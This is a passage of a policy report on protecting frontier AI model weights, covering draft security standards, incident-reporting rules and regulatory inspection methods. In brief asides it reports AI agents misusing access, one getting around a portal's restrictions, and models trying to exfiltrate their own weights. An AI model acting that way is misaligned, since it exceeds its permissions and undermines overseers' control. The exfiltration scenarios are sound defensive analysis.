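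The cap relies on the weights being much larger than the useful data that has to leave. Developers can make that more likely by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer. The draft also calls for extra measures "such as" bandwidth monitoring and detection under SI-4, but "such as" leaves the choice to the developer.

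The requirements for insider monitoring are more specific. PM-12 requires a program that combines information from security, personnel and legal staff. The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of the people with the most direct access to weights. The employer repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow all of this monitoring.

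The draft has no controls from the catalog's families for audit logs, incident response, assessment or risk assessment. The omission doesn't mean the task force considers them unimportant, since a later version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's cloud standard for secret information, which already incorporates FedRAMP High. But a regulator who adopted only version 0.1 would require electromagnetic shielding and not a central log.

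The draft tells developers to ask chipmakers early for security features, because these cannot be added to a finished chip. Its list includes encrypted links between accelerators, protected memory and proof of which firmware is running, but not a record of the transfers that an accelerator starts. Encryption will also hide the contents of those transfers from network monitors, although their size will remain visible. This omission may be harder to correct later, because developers who want the record in the accelerators of 2029 probably need to request it now.

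The draft lists several other problems as unsolved, including what the bandwidth limits should be. It treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to that threat, even though agents have already misused their access at OpenAI. Accreditation is also weak, because the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. The task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance. For a license, it clearly would not, because the license holder would be approving itself.

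The draft's acknowledgments include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that contributors may not endorse all of it. Their involvement probably makes the controls more practical, but it also means a regulator should ask independent experts whether the developers left out anything expensive.

### NIST's overlays for AI and the government's data centers

NIST is planning a separate set of overlays for AI. In October 2026 it renamed the project to comply with an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: two involving AI agents, one involving generative models, one involving predictive models, and one for AI developers. NIST intends to protect model weights, among other components.

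NIST published a concept paper for its AI overlays in August 2025 and had hoped to release a first draft around the end of that year. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), prepared for a workshop in January, was instead an annotated outline covering an overview and the use of predictive AI. The project page still offered no finished overlay when NIST updated it on October 20, so the AI overlays have no clauses to put in the table.

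The overlay for developers would be the most relevant. NIST (2025) suggested linking SP 800-53 to its existing guidance on secure AI development and on the misuse of powerful models. NIST says organizations will be free to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. A law could make an overlay binding, but voluntary guidance can be worded with "consider" where an inspector would need "must".

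Other US work concerns AI for defense and intelligence. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and CAISI among those responsible. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, extending existing programs such as CMMC. These efforts could produce clauses a licensing authority could reuse, but they do not by themselves cover developers that train models for commercial customers.

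In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. He argues that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If he is right, a standard that assumes weak attackers could quickly become outdated, even for models that no foreign state wants.

### A checkpoint lost over an internal link

Suppose a developer has an ISO 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report. Its checkpoint store connects to a research cluster over a 10-gigabit-per-second internal link. An intruder steals a researcher's password and copies a two-terabyte checkpoint to a server in that cluster in 27 minutes. The server has its own internet connection, which the intruder uses to send the file out at 100 megabits per second over the next 44 hours.

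The ISO certificate covered the whole company, which chose to apply A.8.15 on logging, A.8.16 on monitoring and A.8.12 on data leakage. The company's logs recorded the read. Its monitoring plan covered office computers and the main internet gateway, and its leakage filter searched for customer records. The auditor confirmed that these controls worked as described, but nobody received an alert because the monitoring plan didn't include the internal link or the research server's connection.

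The SOC 2 report covered the service that customers use, and its system description left out the research cluster. CC7.2 requires the company to monitor the described system for anomalies, and the accountants tested the relevant alerts. Neither the certificate nor the report was false, but none of the controls they required would have raised an alarm about unauthorized access to the cluster.

Other standards would have done better if the developer had applied them to its research systems:

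| Standard | Required control that could raise an alarm | Why it might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 High | AC-2(12), if the researcher rarely opens checkpoints | The developer defines "atypical" |
| FedRAMP High | SI-4(18), which looks for covert exfiltration at external connections and chosen internal points | The developer may not choose the internal link |
| CMMC level 3 | 3.14.6 on monitoring, with staff on duty or on call under 3.6.1e | Weights may not count as protected information |
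| SP 800-234 (2025 draft) | SI-4 on monitoring | Storage and computing have low logging priority |
| SL5 draft | None that is certain to | Detection measures are left to the developer |

FedRAMP High is the most likely to detect the intruder, because its SI-4(18) control also covers the research server's internet connection. An alert on that connection during the first day and a half could protect most of the remaining file.

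The SL5 draft would probably have prevented the theft without detecting it. The research server would be outside the enclave, and the internal link to it would be capped at ten megabits per second, so the copy would take more than eighteen days to reach the server. Even then, the server would have no internet connection for sending it out. But if nobody noticed the attempt, the intruder could keep looking for another way out, such as the encrypted media that staff carry between sites.

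### Extending a standard or writing a new one

Thiergart and colleagues extended SP 800-53 because high-security organizations already use it and have tested it in practice. Companies that follow it can adopt an overlay more easily, and readers can see exactly what is new. Many assessors also know the catalog already. A new licensing authority would struggle to train enough of its own before the next generation of models.

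The draft overlay for high-performance computing left 228 of its 288 controls unchanged, which shows how much work this approach saves. NIST took a year to turn the public draft into the final version. That is slow compared with AI progress, but starting from scratch would probably take longer.

For detection, a regulator could do much of the work by filling in the blanks. An overlay for a license might contain these entries:

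| Control | What the regulator would specify |
|---|---|
| CM-12, location of information | Every checkpoint and copy of the weights, including backups |
| SC-7 and SI-4(18), internal monitoring | Every link out of a system that holds weights |
| AC-2(12), atypical use | Any read of a checkpoint with no matching job or approved task |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration | An egress limit based on the compressed weights, with a test theft every three months |
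| IR-4(14), security operations center | Staff able to cut off a transfer at any hour |
| SI-4(9), tests of monitoring | Unannounced tests, with a time limit for stopping the transfer |

Each entry is short enough for a lawyer to read and precise enough for an inspector to check. When attackers changed their methods, the regulator could change an entry without replacing the whole standard. The developer could no longer leave out the inconvenient link, as happened in the example.

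One argument for a new standard is that an overlay inherits the priorities of its base. The supercomputing draft keeps a control on water damage but places storage-zone logging near the bottom of its list. A developer could spend months on hundreds of controls that have little to do with stolen weights. RAND sees this danger in prescriptive frameworks, and a short standard written only for frontier models would reduce it.

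SP 800-53 also lacks some of the controls a developer needs to stop a capable state. The SL5 draft took its building requirements from the rules for secure intelligence facilities because SP 800-53 had no direct equivalent. Its controls for accelerators use existing SP 800-53 codes, but most of their content is new.

However, a completely new standard would also have untested clauses, and experts still disagree about the top security levels. The SL5 task force cannot yet give a bandwidth limit, and nobody has shown how to monitor every accelerator transfer without slowing the work. If Congress waited for a standard that solved these problems, developers would meanwhile not be legally bound to take the simpler measures that agencies have required for years.

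Extending SP 800-53 is therefore the better choice for a first license. The regulator could begin with the controls that directly concern model weights and add clauses for egress rates, test thefts and accelerator traffic. Where the technology isn't ready, the new clauses could start as reporting duties. For example, a developer would report which accelerator transfers its logs don't record, and the regulator would set a deadline for recording them once suitable equipment existed.

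Developers could reuse evidence from earlier assessments. If a FedRAMP assessor has tested the central log and the same log covers the training cluster, the regulator doesn't need to repeat every test. An ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report should count for less. Either can help an inspector find the right records and staff, but the inspector should first compare the document's scope with the register of weights.

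## Defining and reporting an attempted intrusion

Even a developer that monitors every link to its weights needs a rule for which events to report to the government. Any network with a public address receives scans and guessed passwords all day, mostly from programs that try every address they can find. If twenty developers each reported 1,200 alerts a day, about the average for an ordinary organization, the regulator would get 24,000 reports a day and could do little with them. If developers had to report only successful thefts, the regulator would learn of an intrusion only after the thief had a copy of the weights. Reports of serious attempts would let the regulator warn other developers while the same intruders are still trying.

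### A scale from scanning to theft

A reporting rule can divide events by how far the intruder got. The duties in the last column are suggestions, and their deadlines come from the American rules for nuclear plants and power grids.

| Event | What happened | Example | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scanning | A program treated the developer like any other address | Common passwords tried on a public login page | Report a total every three months |
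| Blocked targeted attempt | Someone aimed at this developer's weights or staff, and every control held | A fake login page sent to the engineers who manage checkpoints | Report by the end of the next day |
| Partial access | The intruder got past a control but did not reach the weights | A stolen password that works | Report within four hours |
| Access to weights | Someone without authorization read, changed or copied them | A checkpoint copied to an unregistered machine | Report within one hour |

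The line between scanning and a targeted attempt is the hardest to draw, because it depends on the intruder's purpose and logs don't record purposes. A rule can rely on visible signs instead. It could treat an event as targeted if the person or program behind it did any of the following:

- used a current credential, or impersonated an employee who can open weights
- asked for a checkpoint, key or storage system by its internal name
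- came back by another route after a refusal
- went after the same people or systems from several addresses in a coordinated way

A careful intruder can avoid all four signs and pass for background noise. The list will also produce some unnecessary reports, but far fewer than a duty to report every alert would.

TRC, a consultancy that advises utilities, gives the example of an authorized user who tries to gain higher privileges and fails as an attempted intrusion. If the same standard applied to AI agents, a developer with thousands of them would have to report harmless mistakes every day, because agents are constantly refused access. The third sign separates the cases better, since it would cover the OpenAI agent that got around the Medicare portal's restrictions but not an agent that asks for a file, is refused and moves on.

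### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants, so its rules show how detection works as a license condition. Section 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR), requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that its important digital systems can withstand cyberattacks from the "design basis threat", the attacker that the NRC tells plants to prepare for.

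Each plant must submit a cybersecurity plan for the NRC's approval. It must explain how the plant will maintain "timely detection and response", but the rule sets no time limit. Plants keep their detailed procedures on site, where NRC staff inspect them periodically.

The reporting rule, section 73.77, is much more exact. eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Event |
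|---|---|
| One hour after discovery | A cyberattack that harmed safety, security or emergency functions |
| Four hours | A cyberattack that could have harmed them; a suspected or actual attack by someone with access; certain events that the plant has already reported to another agency |
| Eight hours | Behavior, activities or statements that may point to intelligence gathering or planning for an attack |
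| 24 hours | A weakness in the plant's own cybersecurity program, which the plant records internally |

The one-hour, four-hour and eight-hour reports are phone calls to the NRC. A written report follows within 60 days for actual harm, possible harm and suspected insiders. A plant that later finds an event wasn't reportable can retract its report by phone and explain why, which makes it less risky for staff to call before they are certain.

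The rule thus covers failed attacks and even preparations for an attack. The NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications Final Rule* explains that the agency originally proposed a four-hour deadline for reporting suspicious events. After public comments, it extended that deadline to eight hours and set a four-hour deadline for attacks that could have caused harm. Plants therefore have more time to report the events that are hardest to interpret. To help plants decide which attacks "could have" caused harm, the NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* describes an acceptable method of sorting events, and the agency accepts an industry guide as an alternative.

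An AI regulator couldn't copy the wording unchanged, because the nuclear tiers depend on harm to a plant's functions, and a thief can copy a model without disturbing the cluster. For AI, the one-hour tier would have to cover access to weights, even if nothing stopped working.

The NRC can fine a plant more than $300,000 per violation per day, and it can modify, suspend or revoke the license. Closing a power station over one late phone call would be disproportionate, so a fine is the realistic penalty for a single lapse. Action against the license is a more credible threat when a plant fails to maintain its program at all.

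### The power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the security of the American grid, and a nonprofit called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards. Breaking them can cost a utility more than $1 million per violation per day, but utilities have no cybersecurity license that regulators could revoke.

Until the end of 2020, utilities had to report only incidents that had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks". No utility reported one in 2015 or 2016, and FERC suspected that reports under this threshold understated the threat. In *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), FERC ordered NERC to extend the duty to attempts, reasoning that utilities already had to log failed logins and could report them at reasonable cost. Some commenters worried that a broader duty would discourage voluntary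 reports.

The resulting standard, CIP-008-6, took effect in January 2021. A "Cyber Security Incident" is a malicious act or suspicious event that compromises, or attempts to compromise, the protected boundary around important control systems or the equipment that controls and monitors access to it. Disrupting the control systems, or trying to, also counts. FERC explained in its order approving the standard that a utility must report malware on such a system even if the system still works.

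The utility has one hour to report a compromise and until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt. Both periods start when the utility decides what kind of event it has found. It sends each report to CISA and to the E-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing center. The report describes the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the intruder got.

However, CIP-008-6 requires each utility to write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. *Finding and fixing trouble spots in your Incident Response Program* (2022), by ReliabilityFirst, one of the grid's regional overseers, advises that these criteria should be formal and documented, not "a judgment call".

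Utilities across the industry sent the E-ISAC only seventeen reports in the five years from 2021 to 2025. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) lists two in 2021, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024, none of which met the standard's definition of a reportable compromise. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) reports only one in 2025.

The 2024 reports suggest that attacks are more common than these numbers indicate. One utility reported 20 alerts about failed logins from addresses in Wyoming and Florida that used the same username. Another reported two waves of password guessing about a month apart, the second of which locked around 20 accounts. The third reported a foreign address scanning its control network. Events like these are routine on the internet, so many other utilities probably saw them that year and decided that they didn't count.

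Audits support this explanation. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2023) describe an auditor from the western grid's overseer presenting findings that utilities had often failed to identify any thresholds for attempts. NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold*, the page for the project set up to fix this, says that the new standard did not materially change the number of incidents.

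Fixing the language on attempts has proved difficult. In comments collected by NERC (2022), Sunflower Electric Power Corporation opposed any minimum threshold for reporting attempts. At a NERC drafting meeting, one participant didn't want to distract the industry and its regulators with "an abundance of reporting", while the western auditor saw loopholes that needed closing. The drafters conceded in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) that the current language was not clear enough. In May 2025, more than four years after the reporting duty took effect, they were still discussing how to recognize an attempt and determine intent, according to NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025). An AI regulator can avoid much of this argument by writing the minimum criteria itself and letting developers add to them.

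A utility can report only what it notices. Another standard, NERC's *CIP-015-1*, requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the protected boundary of their more important control systems so that they can detect and evaluate "anomalous network activity". MRO's *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey* explains that utilities must keep the data on an anomaly until they have finished evaluating it, and protect that data from deletion.

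FERC approved CIP-015 in 2025 and told NERC to extend it to access-control systems outside the boundary. The first requirements become enforceable on October 1, 2028, according to Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*. That is a long wait for an AI developer, which may finish several generations of models before then. But combining CIP-015 with CIP-008 suits a license, because CIP-015 requires a company to monitor activity inside its network and CIP-008 requires it to report what it finds.

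### What AI laws and bills cover

The AI rules mostly start later on the scale, and two of them start only after somebody has been hurt.

| Rule | Blocked attempt on weights | Must harm follow? | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Not covered | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days; state Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Not covered | Yes, much as in California | 72 hours; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
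| EU Code of Practice | Not named | No separate injury if weights leave | Five days; EU AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Covered if it had a credible prospect of success | No | Seven days; Secretary of Commerce |

Under SB 53, unauthorized access to model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft to California on that ground. Developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This faster deadline would not cover such a theft, because the theft would not count as a critical safety incident in the first place.

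New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule that covered theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments kept the short deadline but moved the definition close to California's. The short deadline is now of little use against theft because the event that triggers it comes too late.

The EU's Code lists the exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach, which makes it better suited to theft than either state law. However, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, disruption and damage but not stolen weights, so a developer could dispute whether theft alone triggers the five-day reporting deadline. The Code also mentions cyberattacks but does not specify whether a failed one counts.

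Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the only one of the four that expressly covers attempted theft. A developer would have seven days to report an event after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that the event has occurred. Reportable events include unauthorized access to weights, evidence that somebody has exfiltrated them, and signs that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights by itself. An attempted theft counts if the developer "reasonably assesses" that it had a credible prospect of success.

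The bill also covers near misses, which are serious incidents that were likely to happen and were avoided only because of luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Developers would have to report an event sooner if it poses an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

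Moran's bill defines weights broadly enough to include a checkpoint from which a thief could run or substantially reproduce the model. But the duty applies only to models the Commerce Department has designated using capability or other thresholds. As with FRONTIER's threshold, coverage should start with the planned training run, because a half-trained model may not yet have shown its capabilities.

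Moran also co-sponsors Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days but excludes incidents during structured testing. The article doesn't mention attempted theft. The July version of FRONTIER would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers.

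### One refused request under every rule

Suppose someone logs in to a developer's network at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday with a contractor's stolen password and requests the newest checkpoint. The checkpoint store denies the request because the contractor has no task that needs it. An analyst sees the alert at 9 a.m. and suspects the contractor. At 11 a.m. the contractor says she was asleep, and the developer cancels her credential. For the nuclear and grid rules, imagine the same events at a power plant or utility, with an important control system in place of the checkpoint store.

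| Rule | Must the company report? | Whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.77 | Yes | The NRC, by 1 p.m. Tuesday; a written report within 60 days of the call |
| CIP-008-6 | Yes, if the event meets the utility's own criteria | The E-ISAC and CISA, by the end of Wednesday; by noon Tuesday if the login compromised the protected boundary |
| CIP-015-1 | No, but the utility must evaluate any anomalous traffic it detects | Nobody |
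| SB 53 | No | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | No | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not | Nobody, unless more evidence shows a serious breach |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Perhaps | The Secretary of Commerce, by the following Tuesday |

The nuclear deadline runs from nine o'clock because a suspected attack by someone with access is enough to start it. The contractor's denial doesn't cancel the duty to report, since a stolen credential could also have allowed an attack that harmed the plant. The grid deadlines run from the utility's decision, which is assumed here to come at eleven. If the utility took until Friday to decide, its deadlines would be later too, which rewards a slow investigation.

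Under Moran's bill, the developer could argue that the theft had no credible prospect, because the store checked for a task and refused as designed. An inspector might reply that the thief had a working password and could have invented a task. If the store had instead been ready to release the file but the thief had mistyped its name, only luck would have prevented the theft. The near-miss clause would then require a report, provided the theft would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

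The event counts as partial access on the scale proposed here, because the stolen password let the thief into the network. The developer would call the regulator by one o'clock on Tuesday and could withdraw the report if the contractor later remembered making the request. Speed matters even though the store denied the request, because the contractor may also work for other developers, and her password for one of them may still be valid that afternoon.

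### The incentive not to look

Suppose two developers each face ten targeted attempts in a year. One has good monitoring and detects and reports eight, while the other detects and reports only one. The second developer would look safer to anyone who compared the number of reports, and a regulator that punished each report would punish the first developer eight times as often.

The wording of the rules can make this worse. If a developer doesn't read its alerts, the seven-day period in Moran's bill might never start, because it starts only when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that an event has occurred. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for nineteen months before anyone looked at them. A stricter clause could start the period when the developer knows of the event or would have known of it from the records its license requires it to review.

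Aviation has tried protecting people who report promptly. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details. If the mistake was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty, though it makes exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA receives tens of thousands of these reports a year. Pilots benefit personally from reporting, which partly explains the difference from the grid, where reporting mostly creates paperwork for the utility.

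Moran's bill offers developers even broader protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty, and the developer remains liable for anything that investigators can establish independently. This protection should make lawyers less nervous about reporting, but it could keep a licensing authority from acting on what it learns. If a developer reported that intruders had reached its checkpoint store three times through the same unrepaired flaw, the authority might be unable to tighten the license unless it could show that doing so addressed a current danger. A better rule would waive penalties for the reported event but let the authority order repairs and punish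 a failure to make them.

Another remedy is to punish companies that fail to monitor for intrusions. Nuclear plants must record weaknesses in their security programs within 24 hours, so an inspector can fault a plant for missing records even if no attack has occurred. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after leaving 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored over about six years, and agreed to pay roughly $3 billion in penalties. Banks have a strong incentive to monitor, but also to report anything doubtful. American financial institutions now file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, and critics say that many serve mainly to protect the institution. An AI regulator can limit such defensive reporting by punishing unread alerts and missing logs more heavily than an honest mistake about whether an event was reportable.

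Confidential filing makes reporting less embarrassing. FERC had grid companies report to the E-ISAC instead of to FERC, and the public sees only an anonymous annual summary. Companies still file few reports, so confidentiality isn't enough when they can decide for themselves what counts. It may also matter that NERC both runs the E-ISAC and enforces the standards, though it keeps the two functions apart. In aviation, a separate agency receives the reports.

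For AI, how confidential a report is could depend on how far the intruder got. A separate office could receive reports of blocked attempts, remove the developer's name and send the technical details to the other developers the same day. If the intruder gained partial access or reached the weights, the licensing authority would need the developer's name, because it may have to order the developer to stop all copying from the checkpoint store.

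## How a regulator could check compliance

A regulator learns from a developer's reports only what the developer noticed and chose to disclose. To find out what the developer overlooked, the regulator has to collect evidence itself or send someone to do it. The table lists six ways of checking, starting with the one in which a developer could most easily mislead the regulator. The costs are rough estimates.

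| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Cost | New target for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own statement | What an executive is willing to sign | Anything false, or that nobody examined | A few days of staff time | Almost none |
| Document audit | Gaps in plans, scope and staffing | Whether people do what the documents describe | Weeks of work | The auditor's copy of the security plan |
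| Inspection of sampled logs | Unapproved reads, missing records, unread alerts | Rare events; acts that left no record | Weeks of specialist work, several times a year | Log extracts on inspectors' computers |
| Unannounced simulated intrusions | Whether staff notice an attack and stop it | Routes and methods the testers didn't try | Probably hundreds of thousands of dollars for a long test | The testers' tools and their list of weaknesses |
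| Resident evaluators | Daily habits, and changes between inspections | Whatever a small team has no time to read | Several full-time salaries | The evaluators' accounts and laptops |
| Live feed of records to government | Current activity, and sudden gaps in the logs | Hostile acts that look normal | Permanent staff on both sides | One store describing every developer's defenses |

### Statements and documents

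A signed statement is useful mainly because the government can punish a false one. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers certify every year that they follow their own safety frameworks and face civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

Defense contracting shows how wrong a company's own assessment can be. Contractors score themselves against SP 800-171 on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

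An auditor who reads documents can catch contradictions, such as a plan that promises night cover and a staff roster that has none, but still depends on what the company wrote. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A licensing authority should still refuse such terms, because a company has the strongest reason to use a veto when the findings are bad.

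### Sampling the records

Random sampling is a good way to test whether staff follow the rules, but it is unlikely to catch a single theft. Suppose staff and programs read checkpoints 365,000 times in a year. If 1 percent of those reads had no approval, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one read was a theft, the same sample would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

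To look for a theft, the inspector can compare the checkpoint store's totals with the register, taking both directly from the systems that produced them, because a developer could leave entries out of an export. The inspector can also choose some servers, search them for weight files, and check whether the register lists each one.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) study how countries could check on each other, but they say many of the methods would also work for domestic rules. They stress that physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. For example, an inspector who has no record of RDMA transfers can at least trace the cables to see which machines could have exchanged data. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for a wide range of claims. A night-shift analyst, for instance,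 may know that nobody has read a certain queue of alerts for months.

Another of their methods, compute accounting, uses a registry of what a data center's chips have been doing. The verifier checks whether the chip-hours it leaves unexplained would be enough for a forbidden training run. A security inspector could use the same arithmetic to look for intruders. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If approved jobs, repairs and idle time account for 14.3 million, the missing 100,000 would be enough for an intruder to use about 139 accelerators all month. Somebody should have to explain the gap, even though it could be a bookkeeping error.

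### How many simulated intrusions are enough

In a simulated intrusion, the regulator's testers try to steal a dummy file while the security team works as usual. Only a few executives know about the test, and one of them can stop it if something goes wrong. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires large financial firms to undergo such tests on live systems at least every three years, with an active phase of at least twelve weeks.

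Anthropic proposes that developers regularly test their defenses, including those of their training infrastructure, and report the categories of findings and the progress of repairs to an agency. A regulator given a category such as "insiders were able to copy files" wouldn't learn whether the response took ten minutes or ten days. Anthropic also supports piloting tests run by government agencies, or jointly with them, as the field matures. These tests would give the regulator the response times directly.

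A developer that stops every test may still have been lucky. If it stops a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it stops all of *n* independent tests is *p*ⁿ. To find the lowest plausible value of *p*, the regulator can ask which value would produce a perfect result only 5 percent of the time:

95% lower bound on the detection rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound falls if the developer misses even one test. The last column comes from the corresponding calculation for one miss.

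| Independent tests | Lower bound if all are stopped | Lower bound if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

A developer that misses a quarter of attacks could therefore still detect all ten test intrusions. A regulator can't run 59 full intrusions of twelve weeks each, because running them one after another would take more than thirteen years. It could instead run one long intrusion a year and add short tests that begin with access already in place, such as an attempt to send a dummy checkpoint through a gateway. Two short tests a month would reach 59 in about two and a half years. By then much of the staff and software would have changed, so the early results would be weaker evidence about the current defenses.

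The formula also assumes that each test provides new information. Suppose that testers send the same dummy file through the same gateway thirty times. Once one alert rule catches the first attempt, it will probably catch the others, and the regulator has learned little more than it would from one test. Statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

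Here *m* is the number of tests in each group of similar tests, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. Thirty tests in three groups of ten, with ρ at 0.5, count as about five and a half independent tests. A perfect result then gives a lower bound of about 58 percent instead of 90 percent. If the results within each group always agree, the thirty tests count as only three, and the bound falls to 37 percent.

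Varied tests have a limit too, because a thief doesn't choose a route at random. A developer might stop every theft through its main gateway and none through its backup service, and an average over both would hide the weakness a thief would look for. The regulator should therefore report each route separately. Sixty independent tests spread evenly over six routes would support a bound of only 74 percent for each route, but that is more useful than a bound of 95 percent for all six combined.

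### Evaluators inside the company

A resident evaluator can see what happens between tests, such as managers moving night analysts to another project. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

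UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms are much better than a veto. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

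Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams with rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell seems right about an evaluation of everything a developer does, but two or three people who looked only at access to weights and the handling of alerts would have a more manageable job.

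Resident inspectors can grow too friendly with the people they watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one nuclear plant. An AI regulator would probably want a shorter limit, because several generations of models can pass in seven years.

Evaluators with deep access are attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators with privileged access to maintain protections that match their level of access. A developer can reduce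 the risk by giving a security evaluator access to logs and alerts but not to the weights.

### Sending records to the government

A live feed would let officials notice within minutes that a cluster had stopped sending logs, but they would also have to deal with the false alarms. If twenty developers each produced 100 false alarms a day, checking each one for 15 minutes would take officials 500 hours a day. They would also know less than the developers' own staff about what was normal on each cluster.

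The American government's experience with central monitoring is discouraging. Its EINSTEIN system monitored the network traffic of civilian agencies, largely for known signs of attack, and did not detect the Russian operation that compromised several agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020. A private security company, FireEye, discovered the operation after finding an intruder in its own network.

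A store of security records is a target too. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. A live feed of security records from every frontier developer would be an even more attractive target, because a thief could learn from it which alerts each company ignores.

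Instead of a live feed, a developer could send the regulator a hash of each hour's logs. Nobody can read the logs from the hashes, and a day's worth is less than a kilobyte. If someone later altered an entry, the file's hash would no longer match the one the regulator had received. An inspector could then rely on the logs at the next visit, at least for events the developer had recorded. This would give the regulator much of the benefit of a live feed at very little cost or risk. Together with sampled logs and frequent tests, it would probably be a better use of money than a government monitoring center.

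### Outside checking in late 2026

Outside evaluation of AI developers is growing quickly, but most of it concerns how models behave. On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

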